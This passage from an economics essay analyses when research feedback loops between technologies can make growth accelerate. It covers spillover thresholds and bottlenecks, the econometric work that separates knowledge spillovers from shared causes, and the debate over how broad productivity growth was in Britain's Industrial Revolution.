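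The same essay describes a model by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl in which researchers gradually lose the ability to search the growing set of combinations. AI could extend the search for a while, but 266 ideas have about as many possible combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. Many of those combinations would also be nearly identical. Jones treats the quality of each combination as independent of the others, but two that share most of their ideas are probably about equally good. A million combinations may therefore offer far fewer than a million independent chances of finding something better.

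An explosion of possible combinations therefore doesn't imply an explosion of output, even if people get much better at testing them. Suppose a laboratory has tested 1,048,576 recipes and then finds a way to test a thousand times as many. With an exponential tail, the best recipe improves by about half, from 13.9 to 20.8. With a normal distribution, it improves by about a quarter, from 4.8 to 6.0. With the Pareto tail in the table, it goes from 1,024 to more than 32,000.

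## Feedback that runs through several technologies

When a laboratory becomes able to test a thousand times as many recipes, the reason is probably progress in another field, such as computing. Computing depends on optics, chemistry and materials, and some of those fields depend on computers. Progress in each field might fade if the others stood still, but the fields might sustain one another's progress if the links between them are strong enough.

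### Multiplying along a loop and adding across loops

Cunningham and colleagues draw technologies and other inputs as points joined by arrows, and give each arrow an elasticity. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose chips that are 1 per cent faster make design software 0.8 per cent better, and software that is 1 per cent better raises the yearly gain in chip speed by 0.5 per cent. A 1 per cent increase in chip speed then raises the yearly gain by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 per cent through its effect on software.

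Faster chips may also help chip designers directly, for instance by teaching them what works. If this direct effect (φ) has a strength of 0.5, adding it to the software loop's 0.4 gives a total of 0.9. A 1 per cent faster chip then leads to a yearly gain that is only 0.9 per cent larger, so the growth rate falls. If chip designers got 0.7 from better software instead of 0.5, the software loop would have a strength of 0.56 and the total would be 1.06. Growth would then speed up with no extra researchers, because the total would exceed 1, the same threshold as for φ alone.

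A loop's strength is the product of its elasticities, so long loops tend to be weak. A loop of four links, each with an elasticity of 0.8, has a strength of 0.41. A single link with an elasticity of zero breaks the loop, however strong the others are.

This calculation assumes that software adjusts immediately to the speed of chips. Software usually improves gradually, through research that also has diminishing returns, so both technologies have to be tracked over time.

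### Two fields that would each fade alone

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive the condition for acceleration in a whole network of research fields. With two fields it takes only a little algebra. Call materials field 1 and computing field 2, and keep the number of researchers in each constant. Their growth rates are

*g*₁ = *c*₁ × *A*₂^*s*₁ / *A*₁^*β*₁

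*g*₂ = *c*₂ × *A*₁^*s*₂ / *A*₂^*β*₂

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants. The spillover *s*₁ is the elasticity of new ideas in materials to the stock of ideas in computing, and *s*₂ is the elasticity in the other direction. As before, β measures how fast proportional progress gets harder within a field.

Growth in materials speeds up when the help from computing outweighs the field's own diminishing returns, which means that *s*₁*g*₂ is greater than *β*₁*g*₁. Growth in computing speeds up when *s*₂*g*₁ is greater than *β*₂*g*₂. For both to happen at once, the ratio *g*₂/*g*₁ must lie above *β*₁/*s*₁ and below *s*₂/*β*₂. Such a ratio exists only if

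*s*₁ × *s*₂ > *β*₁ × *β*₂

When this condition holds, the two growth rates also move into the right ratio on their own. For example, if computing is growing too slowly to sustain the growth rate of materials, that rate falls while the growth rate of computing rises, until both rates are rising.

Suppose β is 1 in materials and 0.2 in computing, for a product of 0.2. Spillovers of 0.5 each way are enough, because their product, 0.25, exceeds 0.2. With spillovers of 0.4 each way, the product is only 0.16, and growth in both fields eventually fades.

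Crossing the threshold makes little difference at first. The calculations in the table start with materials growing 1 per cent a year and computing growing about twice as fast, at the rate that keeps the ratio of their growth rates constant.

| Spillover each way | Product | What happens to both growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.16 | Halve in 1,500 years |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Double in 700 years |
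| 1 | 1 | Double in 75 years |

A century of data would not be enough to tell the top two rows apart. The waiting times are inversely proportional to the initial growth rate, so if materials started at 20 per cent a year, the 700 years would become 35. The exact position of the threshold therefore matters much more for fast-moving technologies than for an economy that grows 2 per cent a year.

With more than two fields, the elasticities form a grid, and the grid's *dominant eigenvalue* takes the place of φ. In the example with spillovers of 0.5, if the stock of ideas were 1 per cent larger in materials and 2.08 per cent larger in computing, the yearly gains would be 1.04 per cent and 2.16 per cent larger. Each of these increases is 1.04 times the increase in that field's stock, so the eigenvalue is 1.04. Growth accelerates because the eigenvalue is above 1. With spillovers of 0.4, the eigenvalue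 is 0.97.

### What a study of one field can miss

With spillovers of 0.5 between materials and computing, progress in the two fields would not fade even without more researchers. An economist who studied one field while the other stood still would correctly find a φ of 0 for materials or 0.8 for computing, but might wrongly conclude that progress in that field will fade without more researchers, because neither estimate includes the spillovers.

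In practice other fields also improve, which causes a different error. Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips imply a β of about 0.2, because research effort grew 6.8 per cent a year and chip density 35 per cent. Suppose other technologies useful to chip researchers were improving 5 per cent a year, with a spillover of 0.5. Their help would be equivalent to research effort growing another 2.5 percentage points a year, so the field's own β would be about 0.27. A forecaster who used 0.2 and then added spillovers from other fields would count the same help twice.

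The estimate for the whole American economy, a φ of about −2, already includes the ways advances in one American field aid research in others. If the estimate is roughly right, American fields together have fallen far short of sustaining growth without more researchers. But a national average could hide strong feedback within a small group of fields.

### Paying for research out of growth

Better technology can also lead to further progress by raising income. Davidson and colleagues combine this economic loop with the spillovers between fields and find that growth becomes explosive if the two together overcome diminishing returns.

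Capital forms an economic loop even when technology doesn't change. If capital receives a third of income, 1 per cent more capital raises output by about a third of 1 per cent. If people save a constant share of their income, investment rises by the same percentage. The loop has a strength of one-third, so growth from investment alone fades, as in Solow's model.

Better technology makes the loop stronger. Once capital has caught up, a 1 per cent rise in productivity raises output by 1.5 per cent. The growth model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes that a country spends a constant share of output on research and can buy research like any other product. Under these assumptions, the extra research spending raises the yearly flow of new ideas by 1.5λ per cent, in addition to φ. Growth accelerates if 1.5λ is greater than β. With λ at 1 and β at 3, the estimate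 for the American economy, the loop is only half as strong as it must be for growth to accelerate.

Even that is generous, because it assumes that more money buys more research. Suppose a country with an income of $1 trillion spends 2 per cent of it, or $20 billion, on researchers who earn $100,000 each. It can employ 200,000 of them. If output doubles while the workforce stays the same, the research budget doubles to $40 billion, but wages double too. The country still employs 200,000 researchers, so the elasticity of research effort with respect to output is zero.

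Higher output once led to more people, and so to more researchers. Now that population no longer rises with income, higher output feeds back into research only through the equipment researchers use, such as instruments and computers. If equipment accounts for a fifth of research effort and people for the rest, the strength of the feedback loop falls from 1.5 to 0.3. Machines that could do the researchers' work would strengthen the loop again, which is why Davidson and colleagues are interested in automated research.

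A single firm faces no such limit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that output in their model can represent one company's revenue, and a company that doubles its revenue can buy twice as many chips without raising their price much. It can also hire researchers away from its competitors, which an entire economy cannot do. A company that keeps reinvesting its profits in expanding its research department may therefore have a strong feedback loop even if the wider economy has a weak one.

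### Technologies with many uses

In the 1990s Bresnahan and another economist, Manuel Trajtenberg, popularised the idea of a *general-purpose technology*. The usual examples are the steam engine, electricity and microelectronics. In *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, Bresnahan gives three criteria: people use the technology widely, it can keep improving, and it enables complementary innovation in the sectors that use it.

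A technology can meet these three criteria without being part of a feedback loop. Satellite positioning, for example, could meet them even if its users did nothing to improve the satellites. *Prospects for an Information-Technology-Led Productivity Surge* describes such a loop in information technology, where widespread use creates a market for further invention in the technology itself. A better processor makes more kinds of program worth writing, and each new kind attracts more buyers of processors.

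Much of this return link runs through sales, but users can also contribute knowledge, as Brown and Sharpe's customers did.

Feedback from many applications can add up even when each link is too weak to notice. Suppose a core technology has a β of 0.2 and ten applications each have a β of 1. Each application gets a spillover of 0.5 from the core but returns only 0.05. The loop between the core and any one application has a strength of 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, far below the 0.2 that the two-field condition requires. But all ten loops pass through the core, so their strengths add up to 0.25, which is enough. With only seven applications, the total would be 0.175 and growth would fade. A historian who examined the applications one by one could reasonably conclude that none of them had much effect on the core.

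The benefits may take a long time to arrive. In the model of *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, each new general-purpose technology leads firms to invest in complementary inputs, and it affects the economy only once enough of these exist. Output and productivity grow slowly or even decline at first, and then growth picks up. The next such technology starts the cycle again. The paper cautiously suggests that electrification and perhaps computerisation followed this pattern.

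If so, the growth rate could be rising only because the economy has moved from the slow part of a cycle to the fast part. Extrapolating the rise would then give wrong forecasts within a few decades unless another technology of similar importance arrived, and the fast part alone gives no reason to expect one.

### Why one slow component matters so much

A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive (Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

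A *bottleneck* is a slowly improving input that limits the gain from fast improvement elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with two necessary processes whose costs add up:

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

In a job with two stages, *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the speeds of the stages and *A* is the speed of the whole job. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ both start at 1, each stage takes an hour, so the job takes two hours and *A* is one-half. Unlimited progress in the second stage would cut its time to nothing, but the first would still take an hour. *A* would rise to 1, so unlimited progress in half the work would only double the speed of the whole job.

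The elasticity of *A* to *A*₂ equals the second stage's share of the total time. It starts at one-half and falls to one-eleventh when *A*₂ reaches 10, because the second stage then takes 6 of the 66 minutes. Any feedback loop that passes through this link weakens at the same rate.

### A spurt that looks like takeoff

Suppose that nobody improves the first stage, but that a faster job overall helps people improve the second. Let the yearly gain in *A*₂ be proportional to *A*₂^0.6 × *A*³, which makes the return link very strong. At the start, the total strength is 0.6 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.1, more than twice the threshold. If *A*₂ begins by growing 4 per cent a year, the equations give:

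| Year | *A*₂ | *A* | Growth rate of *A*₂ | Growth rate of *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 12 | 1.9 | 0.65 | 6.9% | 2.4% |
| 26 | 6.5 | 0.87 | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| 63 | 100 | 0.99 | 4.9% | 0.05% |

The job as a whole speeds up at an increasing rate for about twelve years. Its growth then slows, but growth in the second stage keeps rising until year 26, so anyone who measured only that stage would miss the slowdown for fourteen years. By year 63, the second stage is a hundred times as fast as it was at the start, while the whole job is about twice as fast.

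Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They point out that it can also end because the improving component reaches its own limit. A process that already runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency, however much other technologies improve. Other processes have improved by several orders of magnitude and may have much further to go.

How tight a bottleneck is depends on how easily people can substitute one input for another. Jones and Tonetti give a general formula. If some tasks account for a share *s* of costs and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, unlimited productivity in those tasks multiplies output by

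(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

With *s* and σ both at one-half, the answer is 2, as in the two-stage job. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American output, so unlimited productivity in everything it now does would raise output by about 2 per cent if σ is one-half and by about 6 per cent if σ is three-quarters. For tasks that make up a third of output, the gains would be 50 per cent and nearly 240 per cent. When σ reaches 1, the gain has no limit. The argument therefore depends heavily on σ, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3.

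### How growth can outlast its bottlenecks

Growth can continue only if people also improve the slow components or find a way to do without them. High costs at a bottleneck encourage them to try, since inventors favour the scarcer input when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is below 1. But a larger reward doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a solution.

Jones and Tonetti argue that past growth came largely from moving tasks from people to machines. People improve slowly at a given task, while machines doing the same task have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster. They estimate that if American businesses had used machines only for the tasks they already did in 1950, at least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have occurred, even with machines improving at their actual pace.

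Capital's share of income rose from 35 per cent in 1950 to 42 per cent in 2023, which fits this account. If machines had improved but kept to the same tasks, their share of costs should have shrunk, just as the second stage's share of the time did. The rise makes sense if machines were taking over new tasks as fast as they were getting cheaper at the old ones.

The 87 per cent is much less certain than the capital share. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT estimate how many tasks businesses automated and when, an exercise they call a "heroic measurement". With σ at 0.1, the loss falls to 57 per cent. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

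Jones and Tonetti also used their estimates of past automation to simulate future growth. In one version, machines eventually take over every task, and in a second, people must always do 3 per cent of tasks. Growth rises slowly in both, and the two paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. Growth then explodes in the first version, but in the second it eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

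## How data can separate spillovers from shared causes

Materials and computing can sustain each other's growth only if the knowledge spillovers between them are strong enough. A *knowledge spillover* occurs when one inventor's or field's discoveries make another more productive. Economists can't observe spillovers directly, so they usually check whether inventors in one field produce more patents after another field has advanced. But both fields may be responding to something else, such as a rise in demand.

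Suppose battery inventors and motor inventors learn nothing from each other, but both sell to makers of electric bicycles. Every 10-point rise in demand leads to 10 more battery patents and 5 more motor patents.

| Year | Demand for electric bicycles | Battery patents | Motor patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 105 |
| 3 | 130 | 130 | 115 |
| 4 | 120 | 120 | 110 |
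| 5 | 90 | 90 | 95 |

A regression finds the line that best fits the data. Here, neither field helps the other, but a regression of motor patents on battery patents gives a slope of 0.5, and the reverse regression gives a slope of 2. Someone who didn't know about the bicycles might conclude that battery research has a spillover of about 0.5 on motors, and motor research a spillover of about 2 on batteries. The product of these spillovers would be 1, which would make a strong feedback loop if β were, say, 1 in one field and 0.2 in the other. In any data set, the product of the two slopes measures only how closely the two series move together.

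If researchers could measure every shared cause, they could control for them all in the regression. They can often measure sales or government spending, but it is much harder to measure a change in what inventors everywhere consider promising.

The order in which two fields moved can't separate spillovers from shared causes either, as the late peak in British cotton-gin patents showed. If battery and motor makers respond to the same demand but motor makers take a year longer, last year's battery patents will predict this year's motor patents even without a spillover.

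### The reflection problem

The econometrician Charles Manski calls this difficulty the *reflection problem*. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. An observer who knew nothing about optics or human behaviour couldn't tell whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both, however long they watched.

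Manski was mainly interested in people, such as teenagers who may be more likely to drop out of school if their classmates do. The algebra in Manski (1991), *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, works equally well for firms. Suppose every firm in a field receives research grants of *z* million dollars a year, and the number of patents it produces is

*y* = *b* × *ȳ* + *c* × *z*

where *ȳ* is the average number of patents per firm, *b* is how much firms learn from one another, and *c* is the direct effect of the grants. If all the firms are alike, *y* equals *ȳ*, so

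*ȳ* = *c* × *z* / (1 − *b*)

Firms that each receive a $10 million grant will produce 20 patents each if they learn nothing from one another (*b* = 0) and get two patents from every million dollars (*c* = 2). They will also produce 20 each if they get only one patent per million dollars (*c* = 1) but learn a lot from one another (*b* = 0.5). No amount of data on these firms would show which description is right.

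A researcher could tell the two cases apart by giving grants to only half the firms. Without learning, the funded firms still produce 20 patents each and the unfunded firms produce none. With learning, the funded firms produce 15 each and the unfunded firms produce 5. Real firms would produce some patents without grants or learning, so the researcher would also need a comparison field where few or no firms received grants.

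Researchers also need to know in advance who learns from whom. Manski showed that they can't work this out from behaviour alone, because many groupings fit the same data.

*Innovation Policies* (Van Reenen, 2022), a set of lecture slides, applies the problem to research spending. Economists often remove booms and slumps from their data by subtracting whatever changed for all firms in a given year. If every firm learned equally from all the others, this would remove the spillover too. They therefore have to assume that firms learn more from some firms than others, and decide how to measure those differences.

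### Predicting patents from earlier citations

Patents cite the earlier inventions they build on, so citations give researchers one way to tell which fields learn from which. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, used 1.8 million American patents applied for between 1975 and 2004. They mapped the links between fields using citations made before 1995, then tested whether the map predicted patenting from 1995 to 2004. Because the map used only earlier citations, a boom after 1995 couldn't create the links that appeared to explain it.

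A field is *upstream* of another if the second field cites it. For each field, Acemoglu and colleagues calculated how many patents to expect from recent invention upstream. Suppose that before 1995, plastics patents received an average of 0.02 citations each from coatings patents when they were seven years old. If inventors applied for 1,000 plastics patents in 1990, those patents would add 20 to the expected number of coatings patents in 1997. The full calculation adds up these contributions from all upstream fields and all patent ages from one to ten years.

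Most citations are to patents in the same field. Acemoglu and colleagues left these out of their main estimates, because a field's past and future patenting can easily share a cause, such as rising government funding. They also found that the citation map changed little, with a correlation above 0.9 between the strengths of its links in one decade and the next.

Two fields, chemical coatings and nuclear and X-ray technology, illustrate the prediction. Inventors patented at similar rates in both between 1975 and 1984. About a quarter of nuclear and X-ray inventors' citations to other fields were to electrical measuring and testing, and coatings inventors cited a group of miscellaneous chemical technologies about as heavily. Patenting then grew much faster in the miscellaneous chemicals group than in electrical measuring and testing. After 1995, coatings patents grew twice as fast as nuclear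 and X-ray patents.

Across 36 broad fields, the predictions explained 55 per cent of the variation in the number of patents, largely because large fields tend to stay large. After Acemoglu and colleagues removed each field's average size and each year's overall level of patenting, the predictions explained 14 per cent of the remaining variation. The coefficient was 0.85, so a field with 10 per cent more expected patents than usual had about 8.5 per cent more actual patents. The standard error was 0.17, so the coefficient likely lies between roughly 0.5 and 1.2.

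Acemoglu and colleagues found much smaller effects when they used 353 detailed patent classes instead of 36 broad fields. With the detailed classes, a 10 per cent rise in expected patents was associated with 3 to 4 per cent more actual patents. The figure fell to about 2 per cent when they totalled patents over the whole decade and compared only classes within the same broad field. This suggests that booms across whole broad fields account for part of the larger estimates. But comparing only within fields also removes any real spillover that reaches all classes in a field equally, so the smaller figure may be too low.

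Nearly all of the detectable effect came from each class's ten most important upstream classes. The next ten had a small and statistically uncertain effect, and the rest had no detectable effect. If a nationwide boom had caused the whole pattern, it would be odd for the predictive power to come from so few classes.

### Upstream and downstream fields

The direction of the links provides a better test than timing alone. If coatings inventors cite plastics far more than plastics inventors cite coatings, a knowledge spillover should run mainly from plastics to coatings. There is no reason to expect a shared boom to follow that direction. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore repeated their prediction using *downstream* fields, the ones that cite a given field. They report that upstream patenting was mainly responsible for the effect.

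This counts against the idea that growing demand from downstream users caused the whole pattern. But demand from users is also one way a general-purpose technology such as computing can benefit from its applications, so evidence against demand as a shared cause can also be evidence that this possible feedback link is weak. Feedback could still occur between two fields that cite each other, because each is upstream of the other.

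The results held when any single broad field was removed, but only if at least some computing and communications fields stayed in the data. Spillovers from computing may have been unusually strong in those years. But the internet boom in the same period also raised the rewards for invention in many related fields at once, and the direction of citations can't fully separate the two explanations.

Citations are also an imperfect record of learning. Van Reenen points out that many citations don't reflect a transfer of knowledge, and that many transfers leave no citation.

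Even if the coefficient of 0.85 is entirely causal, it isn't the spillover *s* in the two-field model, which holds the number of researchers constant. When plastics advances, firms may also hire more researchers to work on coatings, and the coefficient includes the effect of the extra patents those researchers produce.

*Technology networks* (Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues, 2018) looks for feedback more directly. It draws an arrow from one field to another if patents in the first preceded patents in the second in the same region more often than chance would predict. It then searches for *autocatalytic* sets, groups of fields that benefit one another, and finds patterns consistent with a growing set of this kind. But the arrows depend on timing, so fields that responded to regional booms at different speeds could be linked by arrows without helping one another.

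### Making research cheaper for some firms

A change that directly affects only one of two fields or firms gives stronger evidence about spillovers than timing or direction does. In the bicycle example, suppose demand returns to 100 in year 6, but a new subsidy for battery research raises battery patents to 120. If motor patents stay at 100, the spillover is zero, even if the first five years seemed to show one.

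Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen used R&D tax credits to separate spillovers from shared causes in a 2013 study of listed American firms. States offered different credits, and changes in the federal rules affected some firms more than others. If a credit makes research cheaper for one firm, and another firm that doesn't qualify becomes more productive, the second has probably learned something from the first. This reasoning fails if governments tended to introduce credits just as a technology was taking off.

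Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen also had to separate learning from competition, because a rival's research may give a firm useful ideas but may also take away its customers. They therefore used two measures of how close firms were to each other.

Technological closeness depends on how similar two firms' patents are. If *T* is the list of a firm's patent shares across technology classes, the closeness of firms *i* and *j* is

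(*T*ᵢ · *T*ⱼ) / (|*T*ᵢ| × |*T*ⱼ|)

The numerator multiplies the two firms' shares in each patent class and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of the two lists' lengths, treating each list as a vector, so identical lists score 1. A firm with half its patents in batteries and half in motors has a closeness of 0.71 to a firm with only battery patents. If the battery firm has built up $100 million of research, it adds $71 million to the pool of knowledge available to the other firm.

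Market closeness uses the same formula with sales instead of patents. In Van Reenen's slides, IBM had a technological closeness of 0.76 to Intel but a market closeness of only 0.01. Its market closeness to Apple was 0.32, because both sold computers.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen found that a firm's productivity and market value were higher when its technological neighbours did more research. Research by its rivals lowered its market value but had no clear effect on its productivity. When they used only the changes in R&D that tax credits predicted, the elasticity of productivity to neighbours' research rose only slightly, from 0.19 to 0.21. Van Reenen puts the resulting social return to research, which includes the benefit to other firms, at 58 per cent and the private return at 21 per cent.

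Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015 and nearly tripled the number of firms, to 1,985. They put the social return at 57.7 per cent and the private return at 13.6 per cent. Their formula for the social return is

(*Y*/*G*) × (*ψ*₁ + *ψ*₂) = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 0.577

where *Y*/*G* is the ratio of a typical firm's output to its accumulated research, *ψ*₁ (psi) is the elasticity of output to the firm's own research, and *ψ*₂ is the elasticity to its neighbours' research. An extra dollar of research therefore raises the firm's own output by about 3.5 cents a year and other firms' output by about 54 cents. The firm's private return is higher than 3.5 cents because it also gains about 10 cents of business from its rivals. The calculation assumes that all firms are the same size and have equally strong links, which makes the exact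 percentages less reliable than the large gap between them.

The new data also show how much a shared cause can matter. The apparent effect of neighbours' research on a firm's market value fell by two-thirds when Lucking and colleagues used only the changes in research that tax credits predicted. They suggest that investors' enthusiasm for a technology can raise share prices and research together throughout a sector. The effect on productivity did not shrink, so the same bias doesn't seem to explain the social return. In the earlier data, however, the same method had almost tripled the market-value estimate, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any one of these figures.

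### A shock to the textile industry

*The Transmission of Sectoral Shocks Across the Innovation Network* (Fons-Rosen and Pu, 2023) studies a shock that began in one industry, whereas the tax credits reached firms in many. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, Europe removed its import quotas on Chinese textiles, and European textile firms suddenly faced much more competition. Governments had set the quotas between the 1950s and the 1970s, so their sizes were unlikely to depend on which technologies were promising in 2001.

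The average textile firm responded by patenting about 4 per cent more. But textile firms whose technology was close to that of other industries, from which outsiders had most to learn, patented less. Fons-Rosen and Pu then looked at 45,012 firms outside textiles in 13 countries. Those that depended more on textile technology also reduced their patenting, cited fewer textile patents and began to draw on more distant fields.

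For a typical firm outside textiles, the effect was small. A fall of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies) in related textile patenting reduced the firm's own patenting by 4 per cent of a standard deviation. But because there are far more firms outside textiles than in it, the total loss of patents outside the industry was three times the gain within it in the median country.

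Some of the affected firms may have made chemicals or machines for European textile mills and lost customers when the mills came under pressure. Fons-Rosen and Pu accounted for trade between industries, and the results held. The fall in citations to textile patents also suggests that knowledge played a part. Their experiment measures only the effect of textile technology on other fields. Measuring the reverse effect would require a separate shock outside textiles.

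Government grants for particular technologies can provide similar evidence. Fons-Rosen and Pu describe a 2022 study in which Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan examined US Department of Energy grants to small firms. For every patent the recipients produced, other inventors produced three more, many in technologies quite different from those the grants targeted.

### Free patents and patented genes

Another kind of experiment changes who may use an existing invention. In 1956 the Bell System, which dominated the American telephone industry, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to let anyone use its existing patents royalty-free. The settlement covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all unexpired American patents. More than half had their main uses outside telecommunications, partly because Bell had worked on military technology during the Second World War.

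*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured what happened next by counting other companies' citations to the Bell patents. Over the next five years these citations rose by 17 per cent, or about 1,000. The increase was 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6 per cent among large, established companies.

The whole increase came from outside telecommunications. Within the industry, Bell's operating companies still bought their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer and refused to connect other companies' telephones. Inventors were free to use Bell's technology but had few customers for a better telephone. A knowledge link can therefore be weak because of the market, even when the knowledge is useful and free.

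Gene patents had a different result. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. Patented genes had looked more valuable before anyone patented them, so simply comparing them with other genes would have confused the patent's effect with the gene's promise. Sampat and Williams used two methods to deal with this and found that patents had, on average, no important effect on later research or commercial investment.

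Watzinger and colleagues compare their estimate of 17 per cent with others. Studies of biotechnology and chemistry found that removing patent restrictions raised follow-on invention by about 10 to 20 per cent. A study of patents that courts had declared invalid found a rise of 50 per cent, but people rarely go to court over unimportant patents, so this figure may not apply to ordinary ones.

These experiments measure how much legal barriers hold back later inventors, and spillovers can be large even where the barriers make no difference. The null result for genes could arise even if later researchers found knowledge of a gene useful, as long as they used it just as much whether or not someone held a patent. By contrast, a positive result like the one for Bell shows that later inventors had a use for the earlier technology.

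### Testing for the return link

Most of these studies follow an effect in one direction, from a neighbour's research to a firm or from an older invention to a newer one. In *Strategic Interactions in Science and Technology Networks*, Balzer and Benlahlou (2026) tested for effects in both directions between science and technology in cancer research, measuring science by publications and technology by patents. Productive people tend to choose productive partners, which could be mistaken for influence between them. To reduce this problem, Balzer and Benlahlou predicted who would work together from characteristics such as a shared institution, and used these predictions in their estimates.

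Being more productive in science made researchers more productive inventors. The reverse effect was too small to detect. Patenting may give scientists new research problems and money, but it also takes time and can delay publication. The study measured how people's inventions affected their own papers, so it could miss effects on other people's research. A new laboratory instrument, for example, might help thousands of scientists without leading its inventor to publish more.

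Bilgin, Faia and Ottaviano, in *Technology spillovers, diffusion and rivalry in firm networks*, traced the spread of advanced technology between firms that trade with each other. When a supplier adopted advanced technology, its customers became more productive and more likely to adopt advanced technology themselves. This is good evidence that adoption spreads down a supply chain. A feedback loop would also require the customers' adoption to lead to further progress by the supplier.

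Even strong spillovers in both directions can be too weak to sustain growth. Lucking and colleagues found that the social return to research was about as high in 2015 as in 1985, and they show that this is compatible with a φ of about 0, well below the threshold of 1. In their model, the social return equals

*σ* × *g* / (*R*/*Y*)

where *σ* here stands for the elasticity of output to the stock of ideas, *g* is the growth rate of ideas, and *R*/*Y* is the share of output that goes to research. If *σ* is 1, ideas grow 1 per cent a year and research takes 2 per cent of output, the return is 50 per cent. Research earns this much because a small share of output pays for all the growth in ideas. The return can stay at 50 per cent for decades while growth holds steady only because research spending keeps rising.

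Testing for acceleration would require estimates of the spillovers in both directions and of β in both fields. With a β of 1 in materials and 0.2 in computing, and a spillover of 0.5 from computing to materials, growth accelerates only if the return spillover is above 0.4. If an excellent natural experiment produced an estimate of 0.45 for the return spillover, with a standard error of 0.1, the likely range would be about 0.25 to 0.65. That range includes both fading and accelerating growth, even before allowing for uncertainty in the other three numbers.

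## The Industrial Revolution as a test case

Between about 1760 and 1850, British inventors mechanised cotton spinning and weaving, made the steam engine several times more efficient, learned to refine iron with coal and built the first steam railways. Potters, glassmakers, papermakers and button makers changed their methods in the same decades. These trades may have helped one another, or they may have responded separately to the same conditions in Britain. Economists who study modern patents face the same problem in telling these explanations apart. The evidence is poorer for the Industrial Revolution than for modern technology, because inventors rarely cited one another and the national statistics are later reconstructions, but it covers the period when lasting growth began.

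### A few industries or many

The history of cotton and iron might be enough to explain the Industrial Revolution if only those two trades advanced, but advances in dozens of trades would require a cause that affected all of them.

In 1981 the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey estimated how much each part of the economy contributed to productivity growth between 1780 and 1860. She used industry records for textiles, iron and transport, made a separate estimate for agriculture, and attributed the rest of national growth to all other trades. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later concluded that the national economy had grown more slowly than McCloskey's sources implied, and each redid the calculation.

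| Contribution (percentage points a year) | McCloskey | Crafts | Harley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textiles, iron and transport | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Agriculture | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| All other trades | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.19 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

Crafts's lower figures for national productivity growth imply that a few modern industries grew up in an economy that otherwise hardly changed. That conclusion rests on an estimate for the other trades, whose productivity nobody measured. Crafts kept McCloskey's figures for individual industries but lowered the national total, so the whole reduction came out of the other trades' contribution. If the true total were a tenth of a percentage point higher, that contribution would more than double.

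Temin (1997), in *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, looked for evidence in foreign trade instead. If British wages are 1.5 times foreign wages, Britain can export anything its workers make more than 1.5 times as fast as foreign workers do. If British workers make cotton cloth twice as fast, hats 1.6 times as fast and soap 1.4 times as fast, Britain exports cloth and hats and imports soap.

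Now suppose only cotton manufacture improves. Foreigners buy more British cloth, mills hire more workers, and British wages rise to perhaps 1.8 times the foreign level. British hats are now too expensive, so Britain starts importing them. If hat-making had also improved, Britain could have kept exporting hats despite the higher wages. Crafts and Harley's narrow view therefore seems to predict that Britain would export fewer kinds of goods as cotton and iron advanced.

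Around 1850 Britain exported £4.7 million of linen, £1.2 million of silk and more than £5 million of hardware and other metal goods, along with beer, glass, soap, candles, hats and parasols. Its imports were mostly food and raw materials. Temin concluded from this pattern that productivity had risen across much of British manufacturing.

Harley and Crafts (2000), in *Simulating the Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, replied that Temin's model left out farming. Britain's population was growing fast, and its limited farmland could produce more food only at rising cost, so the country had to import food and pay for it with exports. Foreigners would buy much more cotton and iron only at much lower prices, so Britain kept exporting its older products too. In one run of the simulation, which assumed no improvement in how people made miscellaneous manufactures, exports of those goods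 more than doubled between 1770 and 1841, much as they actually did. But in the same run, exports of metal goods rose 31-fold, when they actually rose about fourfold or fivefold. The simulation shows that the trade figures don't rule out the narrow view, but it is not good evidence for that view.

Invention was broader than measured productivity growth. British patents rose from about 300 in the 1770s to more than 4,600 in the 1840s, and they covered everything from steam engines to coffins and wigs. A better way to make buttons could be a real advance but still be too small to affect national productivity. The breadth of invention therefore needs explaining even if Crafts and Harley are right about growth.

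### High wages and cheap coal

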